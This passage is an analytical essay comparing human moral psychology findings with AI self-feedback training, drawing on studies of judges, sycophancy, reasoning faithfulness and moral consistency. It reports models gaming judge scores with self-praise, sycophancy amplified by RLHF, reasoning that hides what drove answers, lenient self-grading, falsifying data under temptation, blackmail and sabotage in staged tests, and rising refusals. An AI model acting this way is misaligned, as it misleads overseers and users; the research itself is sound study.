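The four experiments had 2,328 participants, who faced 13 dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and weighing costs against benefits favoured the other. After each decision, they read what happened as a result. For half of the participants, the cost-benefit choice always turned out well and following the rule always turned out badly, and for the other half it was the reverse.

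In the first experiment, the share of participants making the cost-benefit choice rose from 51.8 to 68.2 percent when such choices turned out well, and fell from 55.7 to 44.3 percent when they turned out badly. Afterwards, the group whose cost-benefit choices had turned out well was also 0.56 standard deviations more willing to endorse harming some people to help others.

The effect on real donations was weaker. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that funds conventional medical research. Those who had seen cost-benefit choices succeed gave the first charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 from the others. The third experiment, with 834 people, found no clear overall difference in donations, but it did find a difference among participants whose choices suggested that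 they had learned about strategies. The fourth experiment, in which people donated about two hours later in what looked like an unrelated study, also found a difference among such participants.

Experience changed these people's moral views but didn't necessarily improve them. The researchers had decided in advance which strategy would succeed, and the two groups learned opposite lessons. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, participants even learned arbitrary moral rules from feedback within 30 trials.

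Many of Maier's participants also missed the lesson the experiment was meant to teach. In the second experiment, when rules led to good outcomes, 62 percent of participants were best fitted by a model in which they learned whether to act or do nothing, regardless of which option the rule favoured. Their gut reactions also changed little. When Maier and colleagues asked how they would feel about harmless versions of violent acts, such as shooting a prop gun, the two groups differed by only 0.06 standard deviations.

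### Self-serving lessons

What people learn from a decision also depends on which results they notice. In *Selective attention can bias moral learning from consequences*, Spiteri and Lieder (2024) told participants that their imaginary donation had saved ten children from malaria, and that giving all the extra profit would have saved ten more. Donations rose when participants' attention shifted from their own group to distant poor people, though the second decision also involved twice as much money.

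A later series of preregistered experiments, *Selective Attention Can Bias Prosocial Learning From Consequences*, found that the effect works in both directions. People became less inclined to favour their own group when they attended to how a decision had affected distant others, but could favour it more when they attended to how the decision had affected people close to them. According to UC Irvine's announcement of a talk by Lieder, *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), guiding people through structured reflection on the most important consequences reduces this bias. So reflection can help people learn from experience, at least when someone else guides it.

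The landlord's experience has a more serious gap. His tenants pay their rent every month, which confirms his policy, but he never finds out whether the foreigners he rejected would have paid too. In terms of the formula, the value he attaches to rejecting foreigners keeps rising while the value of accepting them stays where his prejudice first put it, so another twenty years of the same experience wouldn't correct him.

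### What a model's judge never learns

Someone who acts on a moral view can gain several things from the experience. A landlord who turns a family away may learn that they spent the winter in a hostel. He may feel bad about it. He may have a stake in the result, such as lost rent or a fine. The family may also react, by pleading with him or reporting him.

A self-feedback loop usually supplies none of these. In the 2022 constitutional training, the judge compared two replies to a request and picked the less harmful one. The prompts came from a dataset, so no user received the replies, and the judge could only predict from the text what each one might lead to.

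A language model is trained on accounts of more consequences than anyone could live through, including court records of evictions and memoirs by people who lost their homes. Maier's participants also only read about outcomes, and their choices still changed. So first-hand experience may not be necessary for learning facts.

But those participants read the outcome of the choice they had just made. The formula requires m, an evaluation of that particular decision once its result is known. A model can get a good starting estimate of how a decision will turn out from what it has read, but it can't learn from that reading that a particular piece of its own advice went wrong. If the model wrongly expects most newcomers to have two years of local bank statements, it will approve the landlord's rule each time he asks.

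### Checking a judge against outcomes

In some kinds of training, a program can check the judge against what really happens. Alibaba's Qwen team did this in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) when training models to predict how a computer responds to an action, such as what a terminal will display after a command. A language model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

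The models being trained learned to add self-praise to their predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated." This raised their scores without making the predictions more accurate. One of Zhong's self-grading models learned a similar form of reward hacking. The Qwen team doesn't describe its judge as a copy of the model in training, so using a separate judge may not prevent the problem.

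The team's remedy had three parts. For some examples, a program checked the prediction and returned 0 or 1. The team combined the judge's scores with these results at a ratio of nine to one. It also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was predictable, so that praise earned no credit in those cases. Finally, it removed the model's reasoning before the judge scored the prediction.

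The team calls the program's check a "stable anchor" but doesn't report testing it without the other two fixes. The check alone might not have been enough. The team multiplied the judge's average score by five, so both scores had a maximum of 25. If the judge's score was weighted nine to one over the check, failing the check lowered the total by 2.5 points, while raising the judge's average by one point added 4.5. Self-praise that raised the average by more than about 0.56 would therefore have increased the total even if it made the prediction fail.

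The team also tried asking a judge whether a prediction could plausibly have come from a real computer, instead of comparing it with the recorded output. Training barely made progress because the judge too often rejected good predictions and couldn't reliably assess even those that matched the recorded output exactly.

Moral advice rarely has a recorded result. A developer could test the landlord's belief that foreigners don't pay their rent by following up on whether tenants paid, but no program could check whether his policy was fair. Checking outcomes can correct the factual beliefs behind a moral judgment, but people still have to decide which outcomes matter.

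### Realistic scenarios without real outcomes

OpenAI has trained models on moral situations that resemble real ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) had a language model write conversations that test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve fields such as medicine and law. In one conversation, a manager wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, which would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working.

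The reward came from assessing each reply against criteria specific to that conversation, not from any outcome. For the robots, the criteria included preferring the least risky plan that would work, updating only a few robots that were charging, and stating the remaining risk plainly. These criteria rewarded the model for thinking about consequences, but no robots existed, so nothing could go wrong with them and a mistake in the criteria would have gone unnoticed.

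This still worked well. These conversations made up 5 percent of the training data, and on 44 of 53 other evaluations the resulting model beat one trained with the same amount of computing power. Its average lead across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points, and it was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations they compared. The improvement therefore came from the criteria, and a model can improve considerably without learning the consequences of its advice.

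The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the sixteen evaluations that used data from real use of OpenAI's products. Even these assessed what the model wrote, not what happened to the user afterwards.

Refusals show why that matters. The new model refused 2.7 percent of everyday requests, up from 1.5 percent. On an evaluation about users becoming emotionally dependent on the model, refusals rose from 7 to 40 percent, and the model got a perfect score. Refusing may well have been right in many of those conversations. But a lonely person who is refused might call a friend or talk to nobody, and the score would be the same. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that refusals don't explain most of the improvement, since the new model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when they compared only cases where neither model refused.

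### What users' reactions teach a model

Developers can also collect reactions from users, for example by asking them which of two answers they prefer. This feedback comes from outside the model, but training on it can make the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user who is wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share p of the original model's answers agree with it. As in Young's equations, training in effect multiplies the probability of an answer with reward r by e^(λr) and rescales, where λ is how hard training pushes. The share of answers that agree then changes by

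p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(λr) among answers that agree, m₀ is the average among answers that correct the user, and Z is the average among all answers. Sycophancy grows whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

For example, suppose 20 percent of answers agree and get a reward of 1, while corrections get 0. With λ = 1, m₁ is about 2.72, m₀ is 1 and Z is about 1.34, so the share that agree rises to about 40 percent. If the model were already confident of the facts and only 1 percent of its answers agreed at the start, the share would rise much less, to about 2.7 percent.

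The reward favours agreement because of the preferences of the people who compare the answers. When the reward model can represent those preferences exactly, whether it favours agreement depends on the average of log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that people prefer a particular agreeing answer to a particular correction. A strong dislike of a few answers can outweigh a mild preference in most comparisons. For example, if P is 60 percent in nine comparisons out of ten and 1 percent in the tenth, the average is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours corrections.

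To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They also had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others.

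They suspect that the bias is worse when users rate answers to their own questions, since people who express a mistaken view may prefer to see it confirmed, but they didn't test this. They also prove that subtracting the right penalty from the reward for agreeing answers would stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. In the example, the penalty would be 1. But developers would need to know which users are wrong, which is usually what people disagree about on moral questions.

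Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from written rules or AI judges, which might avoid the raters' bias towards agreement. This is a fair argument for self-feedback training. A person surrounded by flatterers might also do better to think alone. But an AI judge may have learned the same bias from human text and ratings, so developers would have to test for it.

The user who reacts to a model's advice may also not be the person it harms. The landlord who asks for a way to choose tenants may be delighted with the bank rule, but he rates it before anyone has applied for the flat. The woman it excludes never sees the conversation, so she can't rate it. To include her, developers would have to look for people who are affected by a model's advice but have never used the model.

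### Whether a model has feelings or a stake

People disagree about whether language models have feelings, and the claims to have them in the output of Zhong's models are weak evidence that they do. If a model can't feel anything, it can't learn from guilt as a person does, or gain the knowledge that Paul thinks only experience can give. This could be a loss, since Maier and colleagues found that participants who reacted emotionally to the outcomes were more likely to learn about strategies. That was only a correlation, though, and those participants also took the task more seriously.

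A judge that gets no information about outcomes can't use them to correct its predictions, whether or not it has feelings. In self-feedback training, the model is changed according to the judge's ratings of its text. This arguably gives the model a stake in its answers, but even if it cares a great deal about its reward, its stake is in how the judge rates the text, not in whether the family finds somewhere to live.

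## Which findings about people have been tested on models

Researchers have tested language models for several weaknesses that psychologists found in human moral reflection. Most of these tests have a trained model answer immediately or after reflecting, without changing its weights. They can reveal faults in a model acting as a judge, but self-feedback training also changes a model to fit the judge's verdicts. Some of the judge's faults mostly cancel out over thousands of verdicts, while others push the model in the same direction every time.

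### The order and wording of questions

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers judge a moral case differently depending on which case they considered just before it. A language model could have the same weakness, because everything earlier in a conversation affects what it writes next. But developers can ask about each case in a new conversation, which contains nothing from the last one, whereas a philosopher would remember the earlier cases.

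Tests on models mostly vary the order of the options within one question. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared people and models on questions about men and women in different occupations, such as firefighter, and put either the man or the woman first. The order made no significant difference among about 600 people. Leaving aside variation due to occupation, order explained 0.2 percent of the variation in people's answers, compared with 12 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 27 percent for GPT-4o. These figures may exaggerate the contrast, because hundreds of answers from a single model probably vary less than answers from hundreds of people, so a shift of the same size would explain more of the variation in the model's answers.

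Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral answers. They conclude that earlier claims about the moral views of language models don't hold up. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) therefore asks every question in both orders, and says it is unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than people.

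*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares how models and people respond to the same realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the first study tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. The models and 285 Americans answered the same 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. The models were more altruistic than the people, but in the moral dilemmas they also had a stronger preference for doing nothing.

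In the second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Unlike people, most of the models leaned towards "no" however the question was worded. For example, a model might answer "no" when the landlord asks whether he should rent to a foreign family, and "no" again when he asks whether he should turn them away. A third study, with 491 people and everyday quarrels adapted from Reddit, found the same two biases in models.

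The more recent *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports contradiction rates of up to 78 percent, but that figure needs some explanation. The experiment gave three small open models four scenarios. In one, you tell your dying mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at the grocery store. Each scenario came with three short arguments about duties, three about outcomes and three about character, and every prompt ended with "Is this morally correct?" An AI system and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic and looked for conflicts between answers to prompts of the same kind.

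The 78 percent refers to seven of the nine pairs of answers about the mother and duty. Over all the scenarios, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 percent. Some of these conflicts are debatable. One prompt presents the lie as a breach of the duty to be truthful, while another presents telling the truth as a failure to protect her, so a consistent person could answer them differently. In one of the conflicts, Llama wrote that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and later that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Most readers wouldn't call that a contradiction. Nokhiz and colleagues didn't give people the prompts, so their results can't show that models are less consistent than people are.

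Rewording a dilemma can also add a morally relevant detail, which may make a different answer sensible. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with 302 dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then spelled out the benefit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced the strangers with the reader's family. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

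The study also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People's willingness rose by 12 points when the victims were family, 11 when the suffering was vivid and 8 when the benefit was explicit. Most models responded most when the benefit was explicit. So people and models both change their judgments, but usually for different reasons.

None of these experiments trained a model on its own judgments, but the formula for preference models given earlier suggests what would happen if the judge had such biases. Suppose the better of two answers leads by one point, so an unbiased judge prefers it 73 percent of the time. If the judge adds two points to whichever answer comes first, it prefers the better answer 95 percent of the time when that answer comes first and 27 percent when it comes second. If developers arrange the pairs so that the better answer comes first in half of them, the average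 is 61 percent. The training signal is then weaker but still favors the better answer.

Swapping the order of the answers wouldn't cancel out a preference for inaction. When the better answer is to act, a judge that adds two points to any answer advising inaction picks the better one only 27 percent of the time, in either order. Collecting more of its verdicts would train the model more firmly towards doing nothing. Cheung and colleagues tested models as advisers, and a judge comparing two answers may behave differently, so developers would have to check judges for this bias separately.

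### Biases that only look human

Models may not have learned their preference for inaction from human writing, even though people often feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow, and have written a great deal that expresses this feeling. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version was biased towards inaction and towards "no". The pretrained version, which had learned only to predict text, showed neither bias, and nor did Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

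This bias probably came from the training that turned Llama into a chatbot. Maier told Dolan that the cause was training on what the company and its users considered good behaviour. Perhaps raters liked cautious answers, and the model learned to be cautious even where caution lets somebody down. A person who hesitates to act may be helped by imagining how they would feel about the harm they had allowed, but a model that tends to say "no" may need different training data.

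A model can also copy a human bias directly, and then the remedy used for people may fail for another reason. If people usually give a certain answer after a certain kind of story, a model can learn that connection without having whatever caused it in people. Telling the model to slow down and think might only make it write what thoughtful people write before they give the usual answer. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, warn against using models in place of human participants in psychological studies.

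Good results can be misleading in the same way. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, describes models that reach the highest level of a well-known test of moral reasoning but score much worse when the language or the prompt changes. According to the review, this suggests that the models match the form of principled reasoning without using its principles.

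Sauter and Schirmer ran most of their tests with the models' reasoning features switched off, but the results barely changed when they turned reasoning on. If vivid suffering had influenced the models the way it influences people in a hurry, we would expect time to think to have made more difference.

### Reasons written after the verdict

Haidt argued that people usually reach a moral verdict by intuition and then look for reasons to defend it. They don't observe the causes of their own verdict, and they want to justify it to others. Whether a language model wants anything is disputed, but it can write reasons that had nothing to do with its answer. If it answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation can't have caused the answer. If it reasons first, the reasoning becomes part of the text it uses to produce the answer, and may or may not affect that answer.

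*Large Language Model Psychometrics* describes an experiment in which Simmons named a political identity in the prompt and found that models produced moral justifications to match it. He called this moral mimicry. A person who argued like a liberal one day and a conservative the next would probably notice, and so would their friends. But the experiment doesn't test the model's own views, since the prompt more or less asks it to play a part.

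In 2025, Anthropic tested whether the reasoning a model writes before an answer reveals what drives the answer. Its researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent. The reasoning usually read like an independent argument for the hinted answer, much like the explanations of the students who said they had chosen a seat for the film.

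In the original constitutional training, Bai and colleagues also had models revise their responses without first writing a critique. They list the benefit of critiques among their main contributions, but their large models' revisions were about as harmless without them. The critiques therefore can't have contributed much to the harmlessness of those revisions, however sensible they sound.

The same researchers found that reasoning did help large models judge answers. They gave models 438 pairs of answers, about half of them written to be difficult, and asked which answer in each pair was more helpful, honest or harmless. Larger models chose significantly better when they reasoned first, and slightly better again when the researchers averaged over five separate pieces of reasoning. Large models may have been able to revise without first listing the faults because the instruction to revise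 already included removing anything harmful, while choosing between two subtly different answers may take more working out.

A model's written reasoning only sometimes affects its answer, and we can tell when it does by removing or changing the reasoning. This is harder to test in people, because a psychologist can stop someone from explaining a decision aloud but not from thinking about it.

The critique comparison is only indirect evidence about a model that trains on its own revisions. Bai and colleagues compared revisions written with and without critiques, but they didn't train a model on each kind to see whether the two behaved differently. They left the critiques out of the training data, so the model they trained couldn't copy bad arguments from them. Training that includes the reasoning is riskier, because a judge that sees the reasoning may reward arguments that merely sound good.

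In the 2025 experiments, Anthropic's researchers also tried ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. At first the model mentioned the hints it used more often, but the improvement levelled off with most of the hints still unmentioned. The questions had known answers, and a model trained on its own moral judgments might do better or worse.

### Reasoning in one's own favour

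People engage in self-serving reasoning only when they have a stake in the answer, as Jefferson did when he considered whether slavery was wrong. They accept weak arguments for the convenient conclusion and look hard for faults in other arguments. A model has no obvious stake in most moral questions. If it advises a landlord, for example, it doesn't own the flat. It might have a stake when the question is about itself.

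*What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* (Naam, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI models edited the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model added rules to make itself more honest and to protect people from harm more diligently. Every model also put the wellbeing of users and society above that of the company that made it.

The result is encouraging because a model that wanted more freedom could have weakened its rules. Naam, a technologist and science fiction author, calls it surprisingly positive. He argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that many competing AI systems are safer than a few powerful ones, and he would like developers to use each other's systems as checks.

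But a model gives up little by adding a rule about honesty to a document. Nearly everything written about good character recommends honesty, and in most runs of Stroganov's experiment, models also included it in the prompts they wrote for themselves. And putting society above the company sounds selfless only if the model stands to gain from the company's profits. We don't usually take people's high-minded mission statements as proof that they have overcome self-interest either.

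A rule about the model's own moral standing would be a harder test, because the model might have something to gain from it. If Claude gave itself more standing, this could be special pleading, but Claude could also be developing a theme from its training, since Anthropic's constitution discusses at length whether Claude might have moral status. Someone could test this by asking Claude to edit the guiding document of a rival company's model. If Claude gave that model just as much standing, it would be applying a general view about AI systems, whereas reserving the extra standing for itself would strengthen the case for self-serving reasoning. Having the rival model edit Claude's document would also help.

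The evidence that models favour their own work is clearer when a computer program can check the result. Some of the models that Pombal and colleagues tested judged their own failed work too leniently, even though they had not been trained on those judgments.

Training can create a much cruder kind of self-interest. The models in *Qwen-AgentWorld* and one of Zhong's self-grading models learned to praise their own work because the praise raised their scores, without needing any concern for their reputation. Unlike Jefferson, whose conclusion suited what he already wanted, these models had no prior attachment to their work as far as anyone knows. Self-serving judgment therefore also occurs in trained models, but in a different form, and a developer can prevent some of it by making sure that self-praise doesn't raise a model's score.

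### Professed values and conduct

Ethics professors disapproved of eating meat more often than other professors did, but ate it about as often. People may fail to act on their conclusions because of appetite, habit, convenience or what the people around them do. A model has no appetite, but other things can make it act against its own recommendations. Reblitz-Richardson's OLMo-3, for example, usually judged that someone should report the true waiting time at a hospital, but when the job was its own, a temptation in the prompt often led it to enter a false one.

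That model and Llama acted on their judgments more often when they reasoned about what was at stake before choosing. They did better than the ethics professors in this respect, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the models reasoned immediately before a single choice, while an ethicist may have thought about eating meat years ago and still has to decide every evening whether to eat it.

The experiment most relevant to self-feedback training is by Kutasov and colleagues. They trained Claude on advice about other people's dilemmas, which it had rewritten after rereading the constitution. Afterwards it rarely blackmailed anyone or sabotaged research in staged tests. So Claude's own behavior improved after it trained on its reflections about what others should do. Advising others doesn't seem to have the same effect on people, since ethics professors don't appear to be exceptionally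 well behaved.

The difference probably arises because training changes a model's conduct directly, while a student who writes an essay against eating meat still wants meat as much as before. The result has limits, however. The tests were staged, and models can sometimes recognise a test. Training also moves conduct toward whatever the revised answers recommend, including any mistakes.

Human experience therefore gives us good reason to check a model's conduct as well as its opinions, but little reason to expect that reflection will leave its conduct unchanged. This also limits what we can learn from Naam's experiment. To find out whether the new rules on honesty affect a model's conduct, developers would have to train the model on its edited document and then test it in a situation where lying would be to its advantage.

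### Considering the opposite

Imagining the opposite result helps people judge evidence about something they care about. The psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed this in 1984 using research on the death penalty. They told some participants to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its findings had favoured the other side. These participants became less biased, but those told only to be fair and unbiased did not. Apparently, people can spot the weaknesses in a convenient study but don't look for them without a specific instruction.

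This instruction doesn't always help. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman encouraged philosophers to consider other versions of each case, the order of the cases still affected their answers. The instruction seems to help more when people are reluctant to look for counterarguments than when they can't tell what has influenced them.

A model will argue against its own answer as soon as someone asks, and constitutional training has it do something similar thousands of times. But in a constitutional critique the model looks for harm in an answer, whereas considering the opposite also means asking what would be wrong with the reverse answer. If a model already refuses too readily, looking for harm will rarely reveal the problem, but instructing it to say whom a refusal would hurt might.

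It is also uncertain how much effect the counterarguments have. In the duty prompts by Nokhiz and colleagues, one argument criticised lying to the dying mother and another criticised telling her the truth. Llama replied to both in almost the same way, calling the question complex, describing the merits of each side and concluding that the answer depended on the circumstances. A person who writes that way has perhaps considered both sides, but a model can do so because careful people write like that. Researchers have to look at the verdict to know whether the counterarguments have any effect.

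A developer can check a model's verdict mechanically, without relying on the model to think it over. The developer asks whether the landlord should rent to the family, asks in a separate conversation whether he should turn them away, and keeps the verdict only if the answers agree. This would catch the habit of saying "no" that Cheung and colleagues found, but not a prejudice, because a model that gives foreigners' interests less weight can do so consistently in both conversations.

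A separate question is whether a model benefits from training on answers it has revised in this way. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one on revisions made after arguing for the opposite verdict and the other on revisions made after an ordinary critique of the same length. The researchers would then give both copies new dilemmas in reversed wordings and count how often each copy contradicted itself. They would also need some cases where most people agree on the answer, since a model can be consistent and still wrong. Without such a result, the success of the 1984 instruction is little more than a reason to try the method on models.

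### Different starting points

Two people can each bring their principles and judgments into agreement and still disagree with each other. The landlord who thinks foreigners matter less may have views that fit together as well as his sister's. Reflective equilibrium allows this because a person can usually make their beliefs agree in several ways, and the result depends partly on what they believed at the start. The same applies to a model that adjusts its answers until its own judge approves of them.

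Models from different companies sometimes seem to converge. All the models Naam tested added rules on honesty and harm. But they had probably learned from much of the same text, so they may never have been far apart on these points. The result would be stronger evidence of convergence if a model trained to put its company first had made the same changes.

Sauter and Schirmer's results suggest that agreement on basic dilemmas can hide differences in how models and people respond when the details change. GPT-4o-Mini agreed with people on 65 percent of the basic dilemmas. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on only 35 percent, but its shifts in response to vivid suffering followed people's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 against GPT-4o-Mini's 0.50. The survey covered just 20 dilemmas, so a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance, and most of the correlations they list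 for the best-matched models are below that level.

The larger comparison of the 22 models doesn't depend on the survey. Models that were more willing than others to break rules in the basic dilemmas were still more willing, by about the same margin, after the details changed. Describing suffering vividly shifted nearly all the models' answers in the same direction but didn't bring them closer together. Two models given the same new consideration may therefore still disagree as much as before.

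Those models weren't learning from their own answers. Zhong's models were, using rewards they chose themselves, and the 60 runs ended with very different characters although they all began with the same weights. Two people with the same upbringing can also turn out differently, but their different experiences can explain that, while Zhong's runs differed mainly by chance. A detailed constitution would probably narrow the range of characters, because it gives every run the same standard to return to.

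### The findings compared

In the table, a finding carries over in altered form if models show something similar but the cause or the remedy is different.

| Finding about people | Does a model have the mechanism? | Tests of a model that answers or reflects | Tests of a model trained on its judgments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and wording affect moral judgments | Partly. Earlier text affects later text, but labels and a habit of answering "no" also matter | Large effects, in some tests larger than in people | No direct test here. By calculation, order bias mostly cancels and a bias towards inaction doesn't | Carries over in altered form |
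| Reasons often come after the verdict | Yes, if the answer comes first. Otherwise the reasons may or may not affect it | Hints change answers without being mentioned. Critiques hardly improved large models' revisions | Indirect. Reinforcement learning on correct answers made reasoning more candid only up to a point | Carries over in altered form |
| People reason in their own favour | Doubtful for ordinary moral questions. Reward can have a similar effect | Some models favour their own failed work. All of Naam's put users and society above the company that made them | Models learn to praise their own work when praise earns reward | Carries over in altered form |
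| People don't always act on their values | Partly. The temptation comes from the prompt, not from appetite or social pressure | The gap exists in some models and narrows when they reason first | Training on rewritten advice greatly reduced bad conduct in staged tests | The gap carries over in altered form. Its resistance to reflection does not carry over |
| Considering the opposite reduces bias | Only in part. Models will argue either side when asked | Opposing arguments change the text more clearly than the verdict | No result that settles it | Not established |
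| Different starting points lead to different equilibria | Yes. More than one set of views can be consistent | Models keep their differences when given the same new details | Even identical starting points led to different characters | Carries over |
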